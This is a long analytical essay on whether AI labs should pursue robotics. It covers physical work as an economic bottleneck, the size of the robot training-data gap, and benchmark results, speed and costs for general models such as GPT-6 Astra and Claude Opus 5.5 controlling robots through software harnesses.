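It also assumes a fixed recipe, in which every kitchen needs 46 hours of fitting whatever happens in the office. In practice, cheap thinking can often replace some physical work. Better designs might arrive as larger prefabricated units that take 30 hours to fit. Better route planning saves driving, and a good remote diagnosis can save a repairer a visit. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of physical work relative to cognitive work leads companies to use about 5% less of it relative to cognitive work. In a standard model where σ stays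 constant and below 1, the limit becomes

(1 / *b*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

With *b* = 0.46, output can rise to at most 2.2 times today's level if the recipe is fixed (σ = 0), as before, and 4.7 times if σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit. The argument for robots is therefore very sensitive to σ, which we can't determine from past data because no economy has ever had nearly free cognitive work.

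The remaining tasks can also change. Gans describes a lawyer who uses the hours saved on routine documents to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. The client gets better service, but a count of completed cases would not measure the improvement. The same could happen in physical work if, for example, a nurse freed from paperwork spent longer with each patient.

The answer also depends on whether work is measured by hours or by pay. The workers most exposed to robots earn less than average, so physical work probably accounts for less than 46% of total pay. Measuring by pay would make non-physical work look like a bigger market and physical work a smaller obstacle.

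A real bottleneck would also make robots worth buying sooner. 中村 notes that Anthropic held wages and the content of jobs fixed in its projections, but in the kitchen example an hour of fitting eventually produces 2.2 times as much, and fitters' pay could rise to match. If wages for physical work rose that much across the economy, robot costs would have to fall by only 35%, rather than 70%, for robots to be cheaper than people for 10% of work. If costs fell 3% a year, that would take about 14 years instead of 40. The estimate is rough because the people who supervise and repair robots would cost more too, and former office workers looking for physical jobs might hold wages down for a while.

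### The case for cognitive work first

Cognitive work now offers labs practical advantages over physical work. It takes up more working time and probably an even larger share of pay. It is also much cheaper to reach, because a lab can copy software and deliver it to millions of people, while a company has to make, install and maintain each robot separately, as 中村 observes. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn billions of dollars a year from general models, while the largest robot businesses sell specialised machines that frontier labs don't make.

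Much cognitive work remains to be automated. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of US employment. Even in those occupations, people used Claude for only about a third of the tasks, according to Anthropic's research on the labour market. A lab could grow for years without working on robotics, by improving its products for programmers and then reaching accountants, lawyers and managers.

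Labs also seem to earn more per conversation from better-paid work. Anthropic reports that work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Because labs charge many customers by the token, this difference gives them a financial reason to pursue highly paid office work before low-paid physical work.

Cognitive automation isn't always cheap, however. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, reports that AI programmers cost far less than human ones at current token prices, but that people remain competitive in call centres and data entry. It also cites a forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that token use will grow 24-fold by 2030. Goldman can earn fees from financing the AI boom, and heavy use wouldn't necessarily bring profit. Language models still compete with people on cost far better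 than robots do, because robots are more expensive than people for almost everything.

Anthropic's economists have also estimated how much AI in general could add to the US economy by 2030. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives their projections for January of that year:

| Scenario | Size of the US economy | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.56 trillion | |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | 1.6% |
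| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | 8% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | 32% |

In the fastest-growth scenarios in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the damage to wages and job prospects falls on knowledge workers. This suggests that most of the automation in those scenarios is cognitive. Anthropic sells AI, so the extreme scenario needs the same caution as a robot maker's forecast.

Even in the extreme scenario, output reaches 1.32 times its level without AI, well below the limit set by physical work. Automating all non-physical work could raise output to 2.2 times that level, even if each unit of output still needed as much physical work as it does now. If the gap between output with and without AI kept widening at its average rate for 2026 to 2030, output would reach the 2.2 limit around 2037. Shortages of drivers, fitters and nurses would slow growth in some industries well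 before then. But a lab that wants revenue or economic impact before 2030 can get most of it from cognitive work, so the argument that physical work will limit growth applies mainly to labs planning for the decade after.

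## How large is the shortage of robot data?

Better software could make robots cheaper much faster than the past trend of 3% a year, but companies need data to train it. The robot data gap is the difference between the data available to train robots and the data used to train language models. The best-known estimate is that collecting enough robot data would take 100,000 years at the pace of the largest project so far. A big enough fleet of robots could in principle cut that to five years.

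### Why language models had data and robots didn't

AI companies trained language models on billions of web pages that people had written for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times what GPT-3 used. The largest models now train on tens of trillions. Text also doesn't need to be labeled by people, because the model predicts what comes next in a passage and the training software checks the prediction against the actual text.

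Much of the web is useless for training models. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* gives the example of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes when researchers removed cookie notices, repeated passages and other junk. But almost every new page added something, even if only a new kind of typo, so models kept learning instead of memorising the same material.

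Training a robot policy requires recordings that pair what the robot sensed at each moment with the movement that followed. People have to make these recordings deliberately. A cooking video shows a hand closing on a jar, but ordinary internet video leaves out touch, joint positions and friction, as 小波 points out in *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). Robot recordings are also less reusable than text. In a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, Fu notes that they depend on particular hardware and surroundings, whereas any language model can learn from the same web page.

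### Redoing the 100,000-year calculation

The estimate comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, first converts the training data of large vision-language models into time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view it all. Text alone is enough to reproduce that figure. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 333 tokens a minute, or 175 million a year without sleep, so

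17.5 trillion tokens ÷ 175 million tokens a year = 100,000 years

The largest models now train on roughly that much text or more. The same method gives only 1,700 years for GPT-3, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the language model chosen for comparison.

Goldberg notes that the largest robot teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in a little under a year. At that rate, a company would need about 100,000 years to match the language models' training data.

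The rate of collection is the easiest part to challenge. Generalist, a robotics startup, had 270,000 hours of recordings (about 31 years) by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. These recordings come mainly from people wearing measuring devices, so they aren't robot data in Goldberg's strict sense. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, which would generate data even faster if the company follows through.

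| Who collects | Years of data added per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The project in Goldberg's calculation | 1 | 100,000 years |
| Generalist, at 10,000 hours a week | 59 | About 1,700 years |
| 20,000 Tesla robots running day and night | 20,000 | 5 years |

Recording a hundred thousand years of robot data would be expensive but not impossible. That is about 877 million hours, so teleoperators paid $20 an hour would earn $17.5 billion in total, roughly half of what robotics startups raised in the first half of 2026. Robots, buildings and unusable recordings would add a lot to the cost. Computing would too, because Generalist's 2025 system processed 6.85 years of recordings per day of training and would have needed 40 years to process the full hundred thousand.

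Varied robot data is harder to get than a large amount of it. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has 22 years of recordings, far more than the dataset in the calculation, but they show machines handling parcels rather than a wide range of tasks. An hour of robot data may also be much less useful for training than the text a person could read in an hour. A robot that records ten times a second produces 36,000 sets of images and joint angles an hour, and most are nearly identical to the ones before.

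The assumption I would least rely on is that robots must learn as much from robot data as language models learned from text.

In Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), the MIT roboticist says that developers can start with a video or multimodal model that has common sense about the world. They then need robot data only to train the model to produce one more kind of output, the robot's actions. Tedrake points out that Google's video generator Veo 3, given a picture of a robot, can make a fairly good video of it doing a delicate task. Some general models can control robots without any robot training, which strengthens this argument. The argument is weaker for tasks that depend on force, because video models aren't trained on force data.

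### Does a robot need touch?

Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids largely on video of people working. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks says this is probably "an expensive mistake". The companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which relied on huge datasets and few hand-written rules. Brooks replies that engineers had carefully prepared the data in all three cases. For example, speech recognisers use signal processing from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a distant listener needs to hear. People have spent generations learning to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words, but have no comparable technology for touch.

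A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match and takes four times as long to light one. The videos show that touch helps a great deal. They don't settle whether a robot could manage with other senses, because the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

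Generalist has the best practical answer to Brooks. In April 2026 it introduced GEN-1, a model first trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings of people and no robot data. With about one hour of robot data for each task, the model reached a 99% success rate at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. The people wore pincers that capture small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Someone using pincers can feel an object resist and adjust their grip, so the recorded movements reflect some of what the person felt, even if the device doesn't record touch itself.

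This is strong evidence that robots can learn commercially useful manipulation without detailed touch data, but not that they can match a human hand. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who observes that folding towels needs only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. Holson's proposed tests for humanoids include cleaning peanut butter off their own hands, which is much harder than packing phones. Brooks and Holson work together at a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so they have a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

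Researchers are also trying to record touch directly. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. In IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the creator of RH20T, a robot dataset that combines several kinds of sensor data, says its recordings let models learn when contact begins and how to adjust to it.

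### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation data fits a robot best because it comes from the robot's own joints and cameras. During training, the policy predicts the next joint angles, and software compares them with what the operator did. The equipment has become cheap. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls for under €5,000, about a tenth of what Plappert's setup at OpenAI cost around 2019.

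People's time is still expensive. *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI* (Demaitre, 2026) describes a site with 100 two-armed robots and a staff of remote operators. This work can be very repetitive. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is holding, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

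Simulation avoids most of that labour and has worked very well for walking. Tedrake told Automated that when researchers train a simulated robot on stairs, bumps and a few other surfaces, the real robot can walk over almost anything. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and six-legged robots, and it worked on real robots without further training.

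Manipulation is harder to simulate than walking. Goldberg explains that it depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Researchers are now starting to train robots for such tasks in simulation. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that they use Nvidia's tools to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Nvidia sells the chips that run these simulations, so its examples probably show the method at its best. Vedder expects simulation to work best as a second stage, in which a policy that has learned by imitation improves through trial and error in simulated copies of real scenes.

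Video of people is by far the largest existing source. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to Goldberg, which would fill more than a third of the gap if robots could learn from every minute. But a developer has to work out the exact three-dimensional movement of each finger from a flat picture, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve that soon. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. The cameras should help locate the workers' fingers but can't measure how hard they grip. Generalist's pincers record movement more directly, but the company has to recruit people to wear them.

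World models could generate experience without a robot or a hand-built simulator, because a policy can practise on their predictions. Nvidia's GRAIL system combines the two approaches. Docca describes it as generating objects and scenes that an ordinary simulator can then run. A world model's main weakness is that it can make an impossible grip look convincing. If it has learned only from video, it has no force measurements, and generating more hours of practice does not provide them.

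### Does more data reliably make better robots?

Language-model companies could justify buying more data and computers because scaling laws told them roughly how much their models would improve. Generalist reports a similar law for robots:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the next movement on a task, *D* is the amount of general training data, and *D*c and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data if α is 0.1, but only about ten times as much if α is 0.3. A company would therefore need to know α for its own tasks before it could estimate how much data it needs.

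A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish the job, so Generalist also tested real robots, using evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more general training data succeeded more often. Size mattered too: models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. The company later compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version that had no general training:

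| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results are good evidence that general training data helps. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret. Generalist's dataset roughly doubled, while the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. But the company also used more computing power, improved its training methods and let the robots learn from their own attempts, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

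Generalist ran these tests on its own product and chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that other tasks fell short of 99%. Physical Intelligence, a rival developer of general robot models, puts more emphasis on experience after the initial training. Its researchers describe in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task* how they use real deployments and trial-and-error learning to get past the limits of imitation. If they are right, the most valuable hours of data come from robots attempting the job themselves.

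### Who can break the circle?

Robots working for customers would record data on contact, mistakes and unusual situations, and the customers would pay for the work. But as Goldberg points out, nobody can collect data from general-purpose robots that don't exist. Few customers will pay for a robot that isn't useful yet, and developers need the data to make it useful.

Goldberg proposes starting with one narrow job and using conventional engineering wherever learning isn't reliable enough. Ambi's parcel sorters combine learned models with older methods for planning and controlling movement. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million packages, and Ambi has used the data to move from sorting to stacking. Waymo's driverless taxis improve in a similar way. Commercial work like this pays for data collection,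 but robots that handle parcels are still a long way from being able to clear a dinner table.

Tedrake's company, Walden Robotics, is trying a wider range of tasks. The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs* reports that the company separated from the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026 and that its robots have worked in a Toyota plant since February. The robots have humanlike upper bodies on wheels, and they load car parts, clean machinery and gather parts for assembly. Stevens (2026) reports in *Data centers to factory floors* that they have worked full shifts since May on tasks that manufacturers had failed to automate or had never tried to. Brooks's forecast that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would take more than ten years to become profitable now looks pessimistic, though Walden hasn't shown that its robots make money.

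Tedrake argues that developers most need data from the tasks their customers care about, and that more capable robots will lead to more deployments, more data and better robots. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* explains why a general dataset can't easily replace data from those tasks. Experienced workers know how to handle a particular part or free a jammed machine, but rarely write it down or film it. There are also many such problems, and each is common enough that a useful robot has to solve it. Tedrake has a commercial interest because he sells factory robots, but his argument fits his evidence that training on many tasks makes a robot more reliable at each one.

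Companies that control a workplace are therefore best placed to break the circle. They can tolerate a clumsy robot, choose tasks where mistakes do little harm, and keep the recordings. Toyota has invested in Walden and owns a plant where Walden's robots work, and Tesla could use its own factories in the same way. Most frontier labs have the general models that Tedrake wants to build on but no factory floor. They would have to find a partner or, as 小波 suggests OpenAI could do, use robots in their own data centres.

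## Can a general model control a robot without robot training?

A lab could avoid much of the robot data gap if its general models could control robots without robot training. They mostly couldn't until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robot safety, reports that an outside group called Robocurve had results from testing Astra on robot arms the next day. Astra usually got a block into a bowl but did badly at fitting a puzzle piece. The following week, Williams reports, an OpenAI robotics employee gave Astra a cheap arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good.

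Larger tests have mostly produced results similar to Robocurve's. The best general models now beat specialised robot models at working out what to do with objects and moving them into place. The general models remain weak at work that depends on force or quick reactions, and they are slow and expensive.

### One cycle of direct control

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, were the first to rank general models against every trained policy on a public leaderboard. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Before each attempt, the model received the task, advice on controlling the robot and a short "recipe", which explained the task and its scoring without listing any movements. The following cycle then repeated up to 100 times:

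1. The model receives three camera images, the positions of both grippers, the joint angles and the number of steps left.
2. It chooses a target, for example "right gripper four centimetres above the red block, pointing down, open".
3. Ordinary software checks whether the arm can get there. If it can't, the model receives an error message and tries again from the same images.
4. If it can, the software plans a path and moves the joints along it, sending 25 commands a second.
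5. The model receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The researchers provided no ready-made "pick up" or "put down" commands, because those would have done part of the task for the model.

The model receives no images while the arm is moving. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) explains that direct control leaves corrections during a movement to the motor controller. The controller has no information about the task. If a block slips out of the gripper halfway through a movement, the arm finishes the movement without it, and the model can't detect the drop until it receives the next set of images.

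### Astra against forty trained policies

Astra completed 22.48% of the RoboDojo tasks, averaged over five kinds of skill, in 2,100 trials. The best of the 40 trained policies, DM0.5, completed 19.34%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% with the same software and commands, so the interface can't explain Astra's success.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
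| Generalisation, including altered scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks, where the trained policies almost always fail. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number on 60% of attempts, and no trained policy got above 5%. But on a tower-building task, the best policy succeeded on 79% of attempts and Astra on 2%. In one attempt, Astra knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a Mahjong task, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the task, while the best policy completed it nine times out of ten.

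Astra had the recipes, which the trained policies lacked, but developers had trained at least one of those policies, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, specifically on RoboDojo's tasks. A robot that fails more than three-quarters of the time isn't useful, whichever model controls it.

Astra did much better on memory in another test. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) at tasks that require a robot to remember earlier events. The top trained entry on the test's leaderboard scored 60.8%. People scored 90.5%, though they controlled the robot through a different interface.

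### How much depends on the harness

The software that connects a general model to a robot is called a harness. It determines what the model can see, which commands it can give and whether it can run code, and it can greatly change the results.

Nvidia's *Astranomy*, a September study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, tested Astra on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks that mostly involve picking things up and placing them. Astra succeeded on 74.8% of attempts, against 51.0% for the highest-scoring trained policy on the leaderboard. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a later Apple study by Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), includes both figures and reports higher success rates of 85.6% with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nvidia had also tested Opus 5.5 on 30 of the tasks, with a success rate of 25.3%.

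Apple's harness lets the model write and run its own code between movements. In two-thirds of attempts, Opus 5.5 used this ability to measure a container before putting anything into it. Apple's researchers also tested which inputs mattered. Without depth readings or information about where the cameras were, Opus 5.5 still succeeded 75.8% of the time, because it worked out the missing geometry from several pictures. When they replaced the pictures with written descriptions, its success rate fell to 36.8%. The harness could not make up for a weaker model, since the older Opus 4.5 succeeded only 35.2% of the time with every input available.

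RoboLab may soon stop being useful as a test. Apple traced 121 of Gemini's 173 failures to the benchmark. Some objects were too wide or heavy for an ordinary grip, and the automatic checker sometimes rejected a correct result.

More time also helps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports on twelve benchmarks in which Astra could study recorded demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra wrote a package of notes, reference movements and code from the demonstrations and consulted it during each attempt. It reached 81.9% on RoboDojo.

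Most of that gain came from the extra steps. Success roughly tripled when the step limit was raised tenfold, so Astra must have succeeded about 27% of the time with demonstrations alone, not much above the 22.48% that Zhang and colleagues measured without them. With more steps, it could detect a missed grasp and try again. Demonstrations helped more when the test closely resembled the recordings. On four tasks from the humanoid benchmark SIMPLE, they raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% with no extra steps.

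A model can also learn from its own practice. Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 attempt each RoboDojo task up to 48 times, told it only whether it had succeeded, and kept the notes and code it saved. In a Mahjong task, it compared a failed attempt with a successful one and recorded that the tile had to be the right way up. Its success rate on new layouts of that task rose from 10% to 100%. Across all 42 tasks, the average rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. The 84.1% is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the practice five times per task and tested the notes from the best run.

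This matters for the robot data gap because a few hundred attempts at a task are very few by the standards of robot training, and the lessons are easy to pass to another model. With neither model retrained, Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model, reached 19.8% with notes from its own practice and 42.7% with Opus's notes.

In Nvidia's ASPIRE, the general model writes a complete control program, runs it, checks the records to find out why it failed, and edits it. According to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), Nvidia's team switched ASPIRE to Astra on the day the model was released and by the next morning had a 99% success rate on the 80 tasks of the LIBERO-Pro benchmark. This rate isn't comparable with first-attempt results, because ASPIRE improves its programs by practising on the test tasks.

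### What happens on real robots

Extra attempts on a real robot take time and can do damage. In trials by Zhang and colleagues, Astra's actions damaged equipment. The twelve-benchmark study also used eight real robot set-ups. Demonstrations and repeated attempts had raised its simulated scores the most, but both were largely unavailable on the real robots, because demonstrations were expensive to collect and the robots often couldn't keep trying.

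The real-robot results differ widely. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra reliably picked objects up and put them down, but completed only 40% of real-robot attempts and failed every attempt at some tasks. Apple's researchers, using Opus 5.5, reported success in 104 of 108 attempts across twelve tasks. On the same tasks, the trained policies FLUX 3 Action and π0.5 succeeded 49 and 30 times, respectively.

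Apple's comparison favours its own system in one respect. When the arm hit something and stopped, Apple's model could clear the error and carry on, while the same error ended the trial for the other two. Without that allowance, Apple's model succeeded 94 times, still almost twice as often as FLUX. It also found solutions that nobody had programmed. For example, it was asked to put a bowl on a plate when the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grip. It slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

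The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between 40% and 96%. Most of Apple's tasks involve moving rigid objects around a table, which requires little control of force. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, varied exactly that. They gave Astra 16 household tasks at three levels, with three real trials of each:

| What the task requires | Example | Real robot | Matching simulation |
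|---|---|---|---|
| Holding and placing an object | Nesting cups | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Controlling force as well | Wiping a whiteboard | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlling force while changing grip | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The simulated and real results are close, so an inaccurate simulator can't be the main reason Astra fails at the harder tasks. The zero success rate comes from only twelve real trials, and a robot that succeeded one time in five would still fail all twelve about 7% of the time.

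It may also be out of date, because these researchers tested the September model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tried it on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that it succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Its success rate at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. It was also the first model to tie a knot in XDOF's tests and the first to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by its predecessors. Because the robot had no touch sensors, Brooks's argument that dexterity needs touch looks weaker for tasks like these, though the model still fails at most of the delicate work people do without thinking.

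Household chores remain difficult. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid after five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 new scenes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a destination, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But none of them put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dish into a dishwasher, the models together got five into the rack. LeCun says a ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher on the first attempt.

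### The speed problem

The most extreme delays come from walking. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had Astra supply detailed body movements for a simulated humanoid. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, at an average of 39.86 seconds each:

250 × 39.86 seconds = 9,965 seconds ≈ 2 hours 46 minutes

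Each call covered 0.12 seconds of movement, so Astra would have had to run about 330 times faster to keep up in real time. The simulator stopped the clock during every call, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one. Even with the pauses, Astra never finished the obstacle course in five attempts.

Walking is the hardest task for a general model to control because the robot must constantly correct its balance. Engineers can leave balance to a small, fast controller and let the general model decide where to go, and the twelve-benchmark study found that this works on a real humanoid. An arm on a table is easier to control because it can stop and wait, even while holding a cup.

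In tests by Bagherieh and colleagues, Opus 5.5's successful trials took 280 seconds on average. The arm moved for 69 of those seconds and waited for the model for the other 211. The two trained policies averaged 44 and 62 seconds in their successful trials, but those were mostly on easier tasks. On one task that all three systems could do, putting a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl, the trained policies took 18 and 20 seconds and Opus 5.5 took 94.

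So the general model was about five times slower at that job. Nvidia's study found a much larger gap per call, about 285 times the delay of π0.5, according to *LEASH*. Both findings can be true if a trained policy makes many more calls during the same task. The time for the whole task should matter more to a lab, and the outlook is better by that measure than by delay per call. If Opus 5.5 could think instantly, Apple's arm would be nearly as quick on average as the trained policies, while doing harder work.

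Models are getting faster. XDOF measured an average delay of 15 seconds per prediction for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 seconds for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, it would reach one second in about a year and a tenth of a second in about two years, which would be fast enough for a robot to save a slipping plate. But two measurements are very weak evidence of a trend.

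Until then, objects that move on their own remain a problem. On RoboDojo, Astra missed an object on a conveyor belt because the object had already moved. The twelve-benchmark study includes a prototype test in which the simulated world keeps running while the model generates its response, and Astra's view of the scene was sometimes out of date before it could act.

### What a completed task costs

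*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra cost about $5 per attempt on a real two-armed robot and chose the right object 90% of the time. Because failed attempts also cost money, the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, or roughly $5.60.

Harder tasks cost much more. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, Galbot's team used 1.132 billion tokens for direct control and completed 13 tasks. The twelve-benchmark study estimates that a million tokens cost about $1, because nearly all are repeated input, which the developer sells at a discount. At that price, each success cost about $87. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a higher figure for the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo.

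| Test | Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost of a completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toropov, choosing objects | $5 | 90% | $5.60 |
| Galbot, direct control | $23 | 26% | $87 |
| Galbot, with a trained policy | $12 | 48% | $26 |
| Playground, hardest real-robot tasks | about $12 | about 10% | $115 |

Paying a person $20 an hour to spend 15 minutes on the task would cost $5, which is less than the cheapest of these, even without counting the cost of the robot.

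Costs could fall quickly for several reasons. A model that succeeds more often wastes less money on failures. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that the $115 tasks will cost about $12 within a year. The projection assumes only that the success rate rises from one in ten to nine in ten, at the pace of the past three months. A better harness also saves money. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that an improved interface cut Astra's token use by 65% and raised its success rate by 14%. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by about a factor of ten each year. If that holds for robot control, Galbot's $87 would fall to about $9 in a year with no other improvement, which is still too much to pay for clearing a table.

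### Letting a general model supervise

Galbot also tested a hybrid system in which Astra supervised the trained policy π0.5. The policy proposed 50 small movements at a time, and Astra either let the robot carry out up to the first 15 or substituted a short correction.

On ten RoboDojo tasks, the hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) and Astra alone in 13 (26%). Published results for π0.5 imply a success rate of about 16% on the same mixture of tasks. Surprisingly, 85.6% of the hybrid's steps came unchanged from π0.5. The hybrid also did best with simulated humanlike hands, scoring 61.6 out of 100 with partial credit, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone and 16.6 for Astra alone. Many of Astra's corrections dealt with missed grasps and dropped objects, from which a trained policy often fails to recover.

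Supervising a robot model can also work less well than controlling the robot directly. On ten RoboLab tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and the hybrid in 46. Developers had trained π0.5 for RoboDojo's tasks but not for RoboLab's, where it succeeded in only 36% of attempts alone, so Astra may have spent much of its effort correcting bad suggestions. Even on RoboDojo, Astra sorted objects better alone. A hybrid is therefore most useful when demonstrations of the job already exist, but direct control was meant to avoid the need to collect them.

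Combining a general model with a trained controller was also the more promising approach for earlier models. Anthropic found that those models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints but could complete some real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. As general models get stronger, they seem to need the trained controller for fewer tasks.

### Did the labs train their models for this?

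These experiments show that a model can control a robot without training for the test, but not that it was never trained on robot data, because outside researchers don't know what data the labs train on. There are two main explanations for the gains. If robot skill is a by-product of general ability, a lab can ignore robotics and still improve at it. If it comes from deliberate training, the lab needs people who understand robots, even if they no longer form a separate team. OpenAI's reorganisation in November could be consistent with either explanation.

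The evidence up to September makes a strong case for general ability. With the same Apple harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35.2% on RoboLab and Opus 5.5 scored 82.8%. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores usually control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). This makes sense because a model controlling an arm through a harness has to do geometry, use tools and work out why its last attempt failed, as a coding agent does.

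The November models don't fit that pattern. In Playground's index, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. At robot control, GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which means about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, which means three times the odds. The gaps hardly changed when Playground also adjusted for general intelligence scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved on its predecessor at coding much more than GPT-6.2 Astra did, but gained only 70 points at robot control, compared with 317 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

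Playground concludes that labs are now fine-tuning their models for robots. It acknowledges that its data can't confirm this, and it sells robot evaluations, so it would benefit if the conclusion were true. Training in three-dimensional work is a plausible alternative explanation. Williams notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with 3D models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. A model that learns to position a gear in design software practises many of the skills it needs to position a robot's gripper.

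General scaling seems enough to explain the September jump but not the November one. Something specific to OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models seems to have helped. A large robotics programme isn't enough to produce that advantage, since Google DeepMind has one and Gemini 4 Carbon stayed close to the trend.

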